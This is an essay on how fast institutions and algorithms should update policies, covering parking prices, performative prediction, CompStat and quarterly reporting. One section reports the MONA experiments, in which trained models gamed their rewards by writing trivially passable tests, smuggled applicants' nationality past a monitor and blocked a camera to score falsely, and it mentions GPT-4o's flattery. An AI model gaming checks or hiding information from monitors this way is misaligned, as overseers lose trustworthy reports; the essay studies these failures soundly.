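The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave incremental policy its nickname in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He imagined an official who has to deal with inflation. The official could rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and compare all possible policies against the whole list. Or he could aim to keep prices level and ignore most of the other values. Lindblom defended the simpler method, although it means guiding policy by one number and neglecting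 much that matters.

His answer to the obvious objection was political. *Assessing incrementalism* reports his view that every important interest has a "watchdog" who will object when a policy neglects it. Policy is also made and remade endlessly, so if a union complains about lost jobs, for example, officials can reconsider.

Popper and Lindblom, writing in the 1940s and 1950s, had in mind reforms that people would see and discuss before the next one came. Software can take small steps far faster than watchdogs can respond. If a shop's software raises a price by 1% a day, the price is nearly 38 times as high after a year. Some interests also have no effective watchdog. The New York pupils whose test scores fell after police surges, or their parents, could hardly have known that policing was the cause. Researchers needed years of records to find the connection.

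Incrementalism therefore supports small steps more strongly than frequent ones. San Francisco's parking meter pricing is close to what Popper had in mind, because the agency can reverse a mistaken price increase at the next adjustment.

### Short horizons in AI training

AI research offers a separate argument for optimizing over short periods. In reinforcement learning, training usually takes into account all the reward a system earns until the end of a task. Training can therefore reinforce an early action because it makes a later reward easier to get, even if that reward no longer reflects good work. Earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want is called *reward hacking*. A hack that takes several steps is hard to catch because each step may look harmless.

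Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to remove the incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training teaches a system in situation s to choose the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + expected later rewards.

MONA teaches it to maximize

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards have dropped out, so the system gains nothing by setting up a later hack. It can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

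In the first of three experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program, which earned reward by passing those tests. Another AI model scored the tests for correctness but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass, so its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. MONA used the same reward information, but its shorter horizon prevented this overfitting to a proxy. Under MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward and wrote better programs.

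The second experiment used invented loan applications. A model summarized each application without the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but the researchers had built the data so that a model could earn higher rewards by using it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality in ways the monitor missed. The researchers confirmed this by changing only the nationality on each application, which made the model's decisions much less accurate. Under MONA, the same change had almost no effect.

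The third was a grid game in which a system earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in. With a long enough horizon, the system learned to block the camera with one box and then score with both, but it didn't do this with a horizon of one step. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's judgements, the system needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with large errors there was a horizon at which it did well without cheating.

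MONA supports fast outcome feedback less than it first appears to. The overseer has to predict an action's long-term value without seeing how things turn out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan experiment on the later decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the model again learned to convey nationality covertly. The protection came from keeping later outcomes out of the training signal and using a forecast that does not depend on them, rather than from measuring outcomes sooner.

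The method also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, a model could still write a program that recognized the test questions and returned stored answers. MONA rules out good plans too if the overseer can't see their point. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and repair.

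A public agency or a company could apply the same idea. A video recommender that learns only from the next click is not rewarded for changing a viewer's tastes so that he watches more next year, though it may still learn to favour misleading titles. But if the company's managers test many versions and keep the one with the most viewing over a year, they unintentionally favour versions that happen to change viewers' tastes in this way, even though each version learned only from clicks.

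### Harm that someone can see and undo

Quick correction works only if somebody sees the harm and can still reverse it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, by the AI researcher John Wentworth, collects cases in which one or both conditions fail. In one, a software executive pays developers to reduce the error messages on his dashboard, so they write programs that fail silently. Updating the dashboard every minute would show him better figures sooner, but customers would be no better off. In another, leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and laboratory tests did not reveal the damage it would do to people over decades.

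In his most extreme case, which is hypothetical, a man asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it in his garage, finds that it works and publishes the plans. He never thinks to ask whether the design could also be used as a bomb. Trial and error fails here both because testing the generator doesn't reveal the danger and because nobody can take the plans back.

Even when harm is reversible, an institution that makes changes more often has to detect harm sooner. Suppose one change in twenty is harmful, and each harmful change stays in force until someone finds and cancels it. If that takes a year, an institution that makes one change a quarter will have an average of 0.2 harmful changes in force, and one that makes a change every day will have 18. If daily figures reveal the harm and the institution cancels the change within a week, the average for daily changes falls to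 0.35. Daily changes are usually smaller than quarterly ones, so 18 of them may do less damage than 18 quarterly changes would. Still, detection has to speed up almost as much as the changes do.

Some harms can be both noticed and reversed. In 2025, OpenAI was able to withdraw an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users within days, because users noticed the flattery and the older version was still available. But ending a policy doesn't always reverse its effects. Stopping a police surge doesn't restore the schooling that pupils lost because of it, and cutting a fishing quota to zero doesn't bring back an extinct fish stock.

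The best reply to Wentworth is that institutions can learn from mistakes before they make an irreversible one. Paul Christiano makes this argument about AI in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a response to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano agrees that developers must get the alignment of a sufficiently powerful AI system right at the first critical attempt, but he argues that they can learn beforehand by studying failures in smaller systems and deliberately simple examples of things going wrong. Faster feedback gives institutions more chances to learn in this way. If a mistake becomes permanent after a year, an agency that gets useful results every month has time for twelve attempts, rather than the two it would have with results every six months.

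Christiano warns, though, that a company can build a profitable AI product without solving the deeper problem, so it may never have to act on what the experiments show. The same is true of an agency whose figures look good.

Max Harms defends a more modest version in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He asks whether a very careful team could start with an AI system that mostly accepts human correction and improve it step by step until it fully does. He puts the chance at about 11%, which he describes as thinking out loud, and objects only to Wentworth's certainty that it would fail. Wentworth answered that people who use something easy to observe as evidence about something hard to observe are often wrong about what they are measuring, so the result may lead them in the wrong direction. He allows that some fields avoid this problem, such as those where enough customers can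 recognize a bad product.

Christiano's reply is stronger for ordinary policy than for a powerful AI system, because most single policy mistakes are not fatal and a city can try a change in one district first. If drivers hate a new parking price, the city will know within weeks and can restore the old one. When the harm is slow, as with leaded petrol, a trial in one district exposes fewer people, but the city would have to run it for as long as the harm takes to appear.

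## The case that relative speed decides the outcome

On a third view, the effect of an update interval depends on how it compares with the response time of the people affected and with the outcome lag. A week between patrol maps is short if offenders take months to adapt to them, but a week between price changes is long if rival shops respond within hours. The response time determines who adapts to whom, and the outcome lag limits how soon anyone can see that a policy is doing harm.

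### Leaders and followers

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies institutions that score people who can change what the institution measures. Earlier work treated this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The institution led by announcing a rule, and people followed by adapting to it. Zrnic and colleagues argue that relative speed decides who leads.

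One of their examples is a spam filter. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers can find wording that gets past it and keep using that wording. The designer should therefore choose the filter that will work best after the spammers have adapted. If the filter instead retrains every couple of hours while the spammers change their emails once a week, an email that beats the morning's filter may fail by the evening. The spammers now lead because they are slower than the filter. Their clicks for the week depend on how the filter reacts to their emails, so they do best with emails that provoke a lenient reaction.

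Zrnic and colleagues call an institution *proactive* if it updates more slowly than people adapt, and *reactive* if it updates faster. Let θ be the institution's rule and μ the behaviour of the population, with losses L(μ, θ) for the institution and R(μ, θ) for the population. Write μ\*(θ) and θ\*(μ) for each side's best response to the other. The theorem is that

- a proactive institution ends up at the θ that minimizes L(μ\*(θ), θ), and
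- a reactive institution ends up facing the μ that minimizes R(μ, θ\*(μ)).

This happens because the faster side adjusts so many times between the slower side's moves that it nearly reaches its best response. The slower side learns to expect that response and chooses with it in mind. Neither side needs to know the other's aims, but people must learn well enough that, on average, they do about as well as if they had stuck with the best single choice.

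Either side may prefer to lead or to follow, and both can gain when the institution is reactive, as a simple example shows. Suppose a lender predicts repayments by multiplying one feature of an applicant's record by a weight. The most accurate weight is 1 if nobody manipulates the feature, but applicants can raise it by up to 2 units without repaying any more. If the feature's natural variance is 1 and all applicants raise it by m, the most accurate weight falls to 1/(1 + m²).

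Applicants who face a fixed weight raise the feature by the full 2 units. A proactive lender expects this and sets the weight at 0.2, so each applicant's score rises by 0.4. If the lender is reactive, raising the feature by m adds m/(1 + m²) to an applicant's score, and this gain is largest at m = 1. Applicants therefore stop at 1 unit, the weight is 0.5 and the score rises by 0.5. The lender's loss from manipulation falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

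Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for *logistic regression*, a standard method for sorting cases into two classes, when only people who belong in the unfavourable class manipulate their features. Whatever the original data, both sides do at least as well when the institution is reactive. In simulations, both sides clearly gained from a reactive institution when people could change their features a lot and at most half of them belonged in the favourable class. When 90% belonged there, or when people could change their features only half as much, it made no difference in the long run which side was reactive.

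The model treats the population as a single player, so its result that fast updating discourages gaming may not carry over to real institutions. In the lending example, an applicant who raised the feature by 2 while everyone else stopped at 1 would gain a full point, because one person hardly affects the weight. Applicants would have to coordinate to hold back, and thousands of strangers usually can't.

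Zrnic and colleagues cite research by Möhlmann and Zalmanson, who found that Uber drivers occasionally arranged to log off together. The apparent shortage triggered surge pricing, and the drivers logged back on once fares had risen. The number of drivers logged on is a proxy for the number willing to work. Because fares reacted quickly, drivers could profit by manipulating this proxy at passengers' expense. A fare based on last week's average would have given them little reason to log off for a few minutes.

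The driver example also shows that "update interval" can be ambiguous. The platform was reactive in its prices, which changed within minutes, but proactive in the formula behind them, which stayed the same for much longer. Drivers could learn to exploit the system only because the formula changed so slowly.

The theorem also assumes a very large difference in speed. Most of its guarantees hold only as the number of fast moves per slow move approaches infinity, and the simulations used 100 or 200 fast moves for each slow one. The theorem is therefore of little help to an agency that updates weekly when people adapt in a month. Zrnic and colleagues also assume that people adapt at a fixed speed. If both sides could choose their speed and both wanted to lead, each might keep slowing down until they hardly interacted.

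### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

A system can change people's behaviour even when they don't try to game it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that expects a borrower to default, charges a higher interest rate and so makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the new defaults, which changes its interest rates and so changes defaults again.

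Whether this cycle settles depends on how strongly the data react to the model. If D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, Perdomo and colleagues call the reaction *ε-sensitive* when

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

for every pair of models. W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single *stable point*, a model that best fits the data it produces, if

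ε < γ/β.

Here γ is a lower limit on how sharply the model's loss function curves, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. For example, suppose a navigation app sends everyone down whichever of two roads was faster last time. It will congest that road, then switch to the other and congest that one. If traffic adjusts within an hour, retraining every hour instead of every day only makes the app switch more often.

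A stable point need not be a good one. This example adds numbers to a model that Perdomo and colleagues describe as a biased coin. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of borrowers. If it forecast a 50% risk of default for everyone, 60% of one group and 40% of the other would default. A higher forecast leads to higher interest, so each percentage point above 50% adds 0.3 points to a group's actual default rate, and each point below 50% subtracts 0.3.

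For the riskier group, the bank first forecasts a default rate of 50% and observes 60%. It then forecasts 60% and observes 63%, then forecasts 63% and observes 63.9%. The process settles at about 64.3%, where the forecast is right and the bank sees no reason to change it. But the forecasts caused about 4.3 percentage points of that rate. Retraining more often would only get the bank to that rate sooner.

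The stable forecast doesn't have the smallest error. The average squared error is lowest when the bank forecasts 75% for the riskier group, although only 67.5% then default. This is because the higher forecast pushes the default rate further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and most accurate models are close together when forecasts affect the data only weakly. Neither model is necessarily good for borrowers. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a 2022 analysis of public policy for learning systems, points out that success in this theory "amounts to ensuring that the population is highly predictable".

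The bank could discover its own influence from its records. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that two consecutive updates are enough in a model of this kind. The bank's forecast rises by 10 points, then 3, then 0.9. Each rise is 0.3 times the last, and that ratio is the strength of the feedback. The calculation works only if borrowers have fully responded before each update and nothing else has changed. A bank that retrained every month couldn't use it, because defaults take years to appear.

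Hardt also shows that retraining can settle when a model's influence is strong, if developers penalize large predictions. For a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video, the update is

f(t+1) = (s + b · f(t)) / (1 + δ),

where s is the part of watch time that doesn't depend on the platform's prediction, b is the strength of the feedback and δ is the penalty. The predictions converge whenever b is between zero and 1 + δ. If b is the same for every video, they end up ranking the videos by s, which Hardt suggests might represent quality.

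If b differs between videos, the ranking can be wrong. With no penalty, a video with s = 3 minutes and b = 0.2 settles at 3.75 minutes, while one with s = 2 minutes and b = 0.8 settles at 10 minutes. A penalty of 1 makes them settle at the same value, and a larger penalty puts them in the right order. Correcting the ranking requires weakening the feedback, because updating faster or slower would not change the order in which the videos settle.

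A bank has the further difficulty that it sees repayments only from the people it lends to. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on such data alone can undermine the guarantee that the model will settle. Even if the bank retrains more often, it does not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

All these results measure time in rounds of retraining, not days. The standard theory assumes that people finish responding to one model before the institution tests or replaces it. According to *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025), this assumption holds when institutions deploy models more slowly than society adapts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, estimates that traffic settles within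 hours of a change in navigation advice, while loan applicants may take years to adapt to a new scoring model. If an institution must learn from real responses and people respond slowly, finding a good model may take impractically long, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution.

### Updating at once or waiting

An institution can change its policy often or wait for more data between changes. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two schedules for updating a model. Under *greedy deploy*, a system adjusts its model after each new data point and uses the new version immediately. Under *lazy deploy*, it adjusts the model on many data points before releasing it.

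In their simulations, greedy deploy did better than lazy deploy when the model had little effect on the data, and worse when the effect was strong. They tested this on estimating an average that shifted in response to the estimate, and on simulated loan applicants who altered their records. Shorter waits between deployments brought faster progress at the start, but longer waits gave better results in the end.

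Waiting can greatly reduce the number of versions people face. Suppose the system collects at least k² data points, up to a constant factor, before its k-th release. In theory, it then needs on the order of 100 releases to bring the expected squared distance from the stable point down to 0.0001, compared with 10,000 under greedy deploy. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that making people adapt to a new model burdens society, so fewer releases may be worth some delay. But in their setting the population reacts fully as soon as a new version appears, so they did not test whether an institution should wait for people who adapt slowly.

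Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, did. In their model, the population's behaviour depends on its previous state as well as on the latest version, and this makes it harder for retraining to settle. In one example, the model θ and the outcome d follow

θ(t+1) = d(t), d(t+1) = 1 + ε · d(t) + ε · θ(t+1).

Retraining would converge for any ε below 1 without the memory term ε · d(t), but the term lowers that limit to ½. At ε = 0.6, the difference between successive models grows by a factor of 1.2 each round.

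Waiting for the population to settle before each update would not help in this example, because the difference would grow by a factor of 1.5 at each update. The first reaction to a new model is smaller than the eventual one because effects build up over time. An institution that measured only the first reaction might wrongly conclude that its influence was weak enough for retraining to settle.

Brown and colleagues also simulated three groups of loan applicants who learned about the bank's latest model at different times. In all the settings they tried, retraining every round reached stability sooner than retraining every third round, although waiting could need fewer retrainings. Waiting was only slightly fairer to the groups that learned late, though the researchers had expected it to help them more. Over the first ten rounds, the best-informed group received 2.37% more favourable predictions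 than the worst-informed when the bank retrained every round, and 2.09% more when it waited.

A rare estimate of how slowly people respond to a real policy comes from San Francisco's parking meters. Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, used data from the city's pilot to model one block of Beach Street. They estimated that drivers make 4.1% of their remaining adjustment to a new price each week. At that rate, only 28% of the response appears within the eight weeks between price changes, and half takes about 17 weeks. A rise of one dollar an hour eventually lowers occupancy by about 16 percentage points.

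With these figures, we can separate how often a policy is updated from how fast it changes. Suppose such a block starts at 90% occupancy and the agency raises the price until occupancy falls below 80%, the top of its target range. A 75-cent increase would eventually be enough.

| Size and timing of price rises | Time until occupancy falls below 80% | Total price rise by then | Eventual occupancy at that price |
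|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents every eight weeks | 36 weeks | $1.25 | 70% |
| 25 cents every week | 12 weeks | $3.00 | 43% |
| About 3 cents every week | 40 weeks | $1.25 | 70% |

Weekly rises of 25 cents leave the block more than half empty, because most drivers have not yet responded when the rises stop. The agency would then have to lower the price. But weekly rises an eighth as large end at the same price and take only four weeks longer than the eight-week schedule. The harm comes from raising the price eight times as fast, regardless of how often the agency adjusts it.

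Ray and colleagues' own simulations do not support long waits either. On this block, results got worse as the time between price changes grew, though other blocks had different best intervals. When the algorithm had to learn only by trying prices and observing the results, it reached the best price sooner with more frequent changes, using steps that shrank over time.

An institution can also update its policy less often without throwing away data. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping each policy in place for several rounds and then learning from the data of all those rounds together. In the paper's simulations, the policy settled faster with this method than with updating every round or with waiting and using only the latest data.

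### Harm that takes a year to show

Drivers respond to a parking price within months, but some harms appear much later. Suppose an institution keeps adjusting a policy to improve its proxy, and each change does some harm that nobody can see for a year. The more often the institution updates the policy, the more changes it makes before the first warning.

| Update interval | Changes before the first warning | Total movement if each change is 1 point | Size of each change if it shrinks with the interval | Total movement with shrinking changes |
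|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month | 12 | 12 points | 1 point | 12 points |
| A day | 365 | 365 points | 0.033 points | 12 points |
| An hour | 8,760 | 8,760 points | 0.0014 points | 12 points |

The count looks alarming, but, as in the earlier example with two goods, the damage depends on how far the policy moves during the outcome lag. With changes of size s, an update interval Δ and an outcome lag T, the policy moves by

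s · T/Δ = (s/Δ) · T

before the first warning. The quantity s/Δ is the rate at which the policy changes. If the institution can tolerate at most M points of movement before it hears of any harm, it should keep that rate below M/T. For M = 6 points, the limit is 6 points a year when harm takes a year to appear, and 1.2 points a year when it takes five. A cap on total change per year would enforce that limit at any update frequency.

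The first warning also concerns only the first change, made a year earlier. Even if the institution stops making changes the day the warning arrives, harm from all its later changes will keep appearing for another year.

The calculation assumes that the changes all push the same way. Software that is optimizing a proxy keeps moving in whatever direction raises the score, so the full 12 points is the better estimate of the year's movement. If the changes instead went up or down at random, they would partly cancel, and the typical movement over the year would be 12/√n points for n changes of 12/n points each. That is about 3.5 points with monthly updates and 0.1 with hourly ones, so frequent updating would be safer in that case.

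The number of changes does matter when someone has to find the cause. If a single change did the harm, an investigator could undo half of the changes, see whether the harm persists, and keep halving the list of possible causes. This takes up to 4 tests for 12 changes, 9 for 365 and 14 for 8,760. Since each test takes a year to show a result, the investigator would have to run the tests side by side on separate groups of people. Restoring last year's policy would be quicker, if the institution kept a copy and the harm is reversible.

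Changes do not necessarily get smaller as updates become more frequent. A team that moves from monthly to hourly updates may run the same program more often with the same settings.

### What this predicts, and why it is hard to test

If relative speed decides the outcome, the cases in the following sections should show certain patterns.

| Case | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Police management and company reporting | Gaming depends on whether a target stays fixed long enough for managers to learn how to meet it. Collecting the same figures more often adds little. | Gaming increases when figures arrive more often, although targets and rewards stay the same. |
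| Patrol maps | Daily updates do no more harm than monthly ones that move patrols equally far over a year. | Daily updates make patrols more lopsided even at the same yearly rate of change. |
| Online prices | Harm depends on the gap between retailers with different pricing speeds. | Buyers pay more when every retailer speeds up equally. |
| Recommenders and chat assistants | Developers catch harm that users notice within days. Slower harm grows with how far the system moves before it shows. | Systems that change very little over a year do just as much slow harm. |
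| Employment programmes | Rules change so rarely that earnings data can correct most mistakes. The danger grows if early results let managers change the rules many times first. | Early results mislead managers just as badly when they change the rules only once. |

The last two predictions are the most doubtful. An early outcome can be a bad guide to the goal from the start, and a manager who bases a single decision on it will choose badly. Relative speed affects how far such a mistake goes before anyone corrects it, but it can't explain why the measure was wrong.

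To test the predictions, a researcher would have to measure people's response time before looking at the results. Otherwise the researcher could explain almost any result afterward, by saying that people were slow to respond if fast updating did harm and quick if it didn't. Ray and colleagues show that response time can be estimated when a policy is a single number and people's responses are easy to count. Response times also vary within a population, so the same update interval may be fast for some people and slow for others.

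Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a population responded to a range of models, and they warn that collecting one could be very expensive or even unethical. Researchers therefore simulate the responses. Perdomo, Mendler-Dünner and Brown, each with colleagues, ran simulations on the same credit records and assumed how borrowers would react. Such simulations can show what follows from an assumption about behaviour, but not whether borrowers behave that way. Brown and colleagues add that an institution has no clear way to verify that a population's responses follow any fixed pattern.

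The outcome lag is harder still to measure, because nobody knows the lag of a harm that hasn't yet appeared. A city can use past price changes to estimate how long drivers take to respond, but the companies that first sold leaded petrol could not have calculated a safe rate of expansion, because the formula depends on T and the full damage took decades to emerge.

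## Does frequent measurement distort behaviour? Police management and company reporting

Police forces and companies moved to faster measurement decades ago, so their records can be used to test the argument. Measuring more often might distort behaviour by itself, or the distortion might come from the *stakes*, meaning what people gain or lose depending on the number. If frequency is the cause, gaming should increase when figures arrive more often, even if rewards stay the same. If the stakes are the cause, an institution can measure as often as it likes without distorting behaviour, provided that nobody's career depends on the result.

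### CompStat

In 1994 the New York police introduced CompStat, a management system built on recent crime figures. Before then, according to City Journal, a magazine of the Manhattan Institute think tank, the department's leaders got crime data only six months after the crime. Under CompStat they mapped recent crimes, set targets and questioned precinct commanders at weekly, often combative meetings. Commanders passed the pressure on to their officers. CompStat became standard in American policing, and similar systems spread to other public agencies.

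The new system therefore increased the frequency of measurement and the stakes at the same time. Feedback arrived much sooner, and commanders now had to defend bad figures in front of their superiors.

*Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (Eckhouse, 2020) describes a case in which this pressure defeated the system's purpose. In 2002 a man committed a string of sexual assaults in one New York neighbourhood. Police who needed to show weekly falls in crime recorded the attacks as criminal trespass or other misdemeanours. CompStat was supposed to reveal patterns like this one, but nobody noticed it for two months, until the man confessed and a detective went back through the precinct's complaints.

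### When slow work looks like no work

Eckhouse explains such behaviour with a model of an officer and a supervisor. The officer can shirk, do long-term work such as a complex investigation, or do guaranteed work such as arresting people for carrying drugs. Long-term work succeeds with probability p. Until it does, the supervisor cannot tell it from shirking and so punishes both.

Let S, L and G be what shirking, long-term work and guaranteed work are worth to the officer before any penalty. If the supervisor checks with probability m and the penalty is z, the officer can expect

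- S − mz from shirking,
- L − (1 − p)mz from long-term work, and
- G from guaranteed work.

Suppose S is 11, L is 10, G is 7, p is 0.4 and z is 10.

| Probability of a check | Shirking | Long-term work | Guaranteed work | Officer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 7.0 | Shirking |
| 0.4 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 7.0 | Long-term work |
| 0.7 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 7.0 | Guaranteed work |

The officer shirks when the probability of a check is below 0.25, does long-term work between 0.25 and 0.5, and chases quick arrests above 0.5. Some monitoring prevents shirking, but too much makes the officer switch to quick arrests, even though the officer and the manager would both prefer the long-term work.

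The useful middle range also disappears if p falls below 0.25 and the other numbers stay the same. Long-term work is then never the best choice, and the officer goes straight from shirking to quick arrests. This may be common in policing. Eckhouse points out that excellent work on relations with residents may have no visible result until one of them helps to solve a crime.

Since m and z appear only as a product, doubling the chance of a check has the same effect as doubling the penalty. A supervisor can therefore offset more monitoring with milder penalties. If the penalty in the example were 4 instead of 10, the officer would do long-term work even if the supervisor checked every time. This supports the view that stakes matter more than measurement.

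But m is the probability of a single check, and the model doesn't include time. To add it, suppose that an investigation has a 4% chance of producing a result each week, and that a result satisfies the supervisor for the rest of the quarter. At a quarterly review, the officer has a 41% chance of having something to show, about the same as before. Now suppose the supervisor holds weekly reviews and cuts each penalty to a thirteenth. An officer who shirks all quarter can expect the same total penalty as before. For an officer who investigates, the expected penalty rises from 5.9m to 7.6m, because several reviews may take place before he gets a result. This increase is just large enough that long-term work is never the best choice.

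If the supervisor instead keeps the full penalty at every weekly review, the officer switches to quick arrests once the chance of a check exceeds about 3%. More frequent review therefore has a moderate effect by itself here, and a very large one if each extra review raises the total stakes.

### What happened in American cities

To test her model, Eckhouse compared 47 police departments in large American cities before and after they adopted CompStat or something like it. She used data from 1990 to 2013 and allowed for lasting differences between cities and for national changes from year to year.

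After adopting CompStat, a department made at least 3,500 more arrests a year for minor offences such as vandalism, drunkenness and drug possession. That is about 12% of the number a typical department made. The estimate is over 20,000 when New York is included, mainly because its police force is so large.

Manipulated records are hard to study because researchers see only the altered version. Eckhouse therefore looked at rape reports that police had marked "unfounded", meaning they had concluded that no crime took place. Police can justify this more easily for rape than for other crimes because many people wrongly believe that false reports of rape are common. The share of rapes marked unfounded averaged 6.8%, and CompStat raised it by 1.9 percentage points. The shares for car theft and murder hardly changed, so better record-keeping probably doesn't explain the increase.

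Eckhouse found no fall in serious crime. Her crime figures came from the police, who had reason to record fewer serious crimes, so the figures should have exaggerated any fall. Departments recorded solving a larger share of serious crimes, but for rape, more than half of the improvement came from an increase in cases marked "unfounded".

Cities chose when to adopt CompStat, and another change in policing could have come at the same time. Eckhouse found no sign that crime trends already differed in the years before adoption. The larger problem for the question of frequency is that she compared departments with and without the whole system. No department in her data moved from monthly to weekly meetings while keeping the same targets and penalties.

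Pasha, Kroll and Ash found a more favourable result on crime. In 14 years of data from small and medium-sized cities, CompStat was associated with some reduction in crime, though this varied by type of crime, and the cities that adopted it already had different trends from those that didn't. They also found that CompStat raised the risk of arrest for Black people, especially juveniles. Their explanation is that leaders who press hard on a few measured outcomes tend to improve those and neglect others, such as equity. Eckhouse studied much larger cities, so both findings on crime could be right.

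CompStat's defenders argue that its critics exaggerate the manipulation. The criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman surveyed retired New York commanders, and 157 of 309 said they knew of changes to crime reports. The magazine City Journal objects that many of them may have heard about the same few cases. It also points to the department's audits, which covered 47,510 crime reports in 2009, up from 29,277 in 1999. The share of misclassified reports fell from 4.4% in 2000 to 1.5% in 2009. Murders, which are hard to hide, fell by 77%.

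The fall in murders makes it very unlikely that New York's police invented most of the drop in crime. But it doesn't show that CompStat caused the drop, because crime also fell in many other cities in the 1990s, as the magazine acknowledges. The audits are better evidence for the defence. They are a slow check on a fast measure, much like the slow loops Hillel Wayne recommends adding to fast ones. But an audit of crime reports can't find a crime that nobody wrote down, and it isn't relevant to the extra minor arrests, which really took place.

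### Companies that had to report more often

The effects of frequency and stakes are easier to separate in company reporting, because regulators changed how often companies reported without changing managers' contracts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required annual reports from 1934, half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly reports from 1970. Many companies were already reporting quarterly by then because the New York Stock Exchange had pressed them to.

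Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, used these differences in timing. They matched 545 cases from 1950 to 1970, in which the SEC or the American Stock Exchange had pushed a company into reporting more often, with companies of similar size in the same broad industry whose reporting did not change. Then they compared how investment changed in the two groups from the five years before the increase in reporting to the five years after.

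The companies that had to report more often cut their investment in fixed assets, such as factories and equipment, by about 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets a year relative to the others. The 1.9% figure is for capital spending, which averaged 8.6% of assets in the wider sample, so the cut was roughly a fifth of that average. The reduction lasted at least five years.

The companies performed worse after cutting investment, whereas they should have become more productive if more frequent reports had stopped managers from wasting money. In the third to fifth years, their return on assets was 1.4 percentage points lower relative to the comparison group, and their sales growth was 5.8 points lower. The cuts were concentrated in industries where investments pay off slowly, where they came to about 3% of assets. Companies in faster industries showed no clear change. Slow investment, like slow police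 work, seems to have suffered because it looks the same as failure in an early report.

Before the change, the companies that had to start reporting more often were investing more than the comparison group, and afterwards the two groups were level. Kraft and colleagues expected this, since the comparison companies already reported quarterly and should already have cut back. But companies that invest unusually heavily may drift back toward the average anyway, which leaves room for doubt about whether more frequent reporting caused the change. The evidence against that explanation is that the two groups had not begun to converge in the two years before the change.

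These results count against the relative-speed view, which predicts that collecting the same figures more often adds little. But more frequent reporting also made the measure worse, because a quarterly report gives the profit from a shorter period, which leaves out more of what an investment will eventually earn. Kraft and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of the income an investment produced over six years came in the first year.

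Theory predicts deeper cuts where managers' pay or jobs depend more on the current share price. They could not test this either, because data on how closely pay and jobs were tied to the share price were not available for the period.

### Impatient shareholders

Managers might cut long-term investment even if they had no careers to protect. In *How Frequent Financial Reporting Causes Managerial Short-Termism*, Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues (2012) model a manager who cares only about the company's current shareholders. The manager chooses between a short-term and a long-term project that cost the same. The long-term project is worth more overall but brings in less cash in the first period. Investors can see that the company has invested, but not which project it chose.

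Shareholders sell after one period with probability α, and otherwise after two. If P₁ and P₂ are the share prices at those times, the manager maximizes

α · E[P₁] + (1 − α) · E[P₂].

Suppose the company reports after each period, and the short-term project would raise the expected first price by 6 and lower the expected second price by 4. The manager chooses it if 6α is greater than 4(1 − α), that is, when α is above 0.4. If the company reports only after the second period, the choice of project can't affect the first price, so the manager chooses the long-term project however impatient the shareholders are.

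Investors expect the manager to choose the short-term project and value the company accordingly. If the manager chose the long-term project instead, investors would still assume the worse, short-term one, and the long-term project's weak early cash flow would lower the first price further.

If investors knew everything the manager knew, even very frequent reports would do no harm, because the first price would already reflect all the later earnings. Short-termism in this model therefore requires frequent reports, impatient shareholders and an information gap together. High stakes, meaning a large weight α on the early price, are not enough alone, and neither are frequent reports.

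Frequent reports also have a benefit in the model, because they discourage managers from investing in projects that are likely to lose money. Gigler and colleagues prove that frequent reporting is better when shareholders are patient enough for the manager to choose the long-term project despite it.

Bhojraj and Libby ran the experiment that comes closest to a direct test. They asked experienced financial managers to make investment decisions, and varied how often the managers had to report and how much pressure they faced from the share price. According to Gigler and colleagues, who cite the experiment, managers became short-sighted when price pressure was intense and reports were frequent, as the model predicts.

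### Britain's reports without numbers

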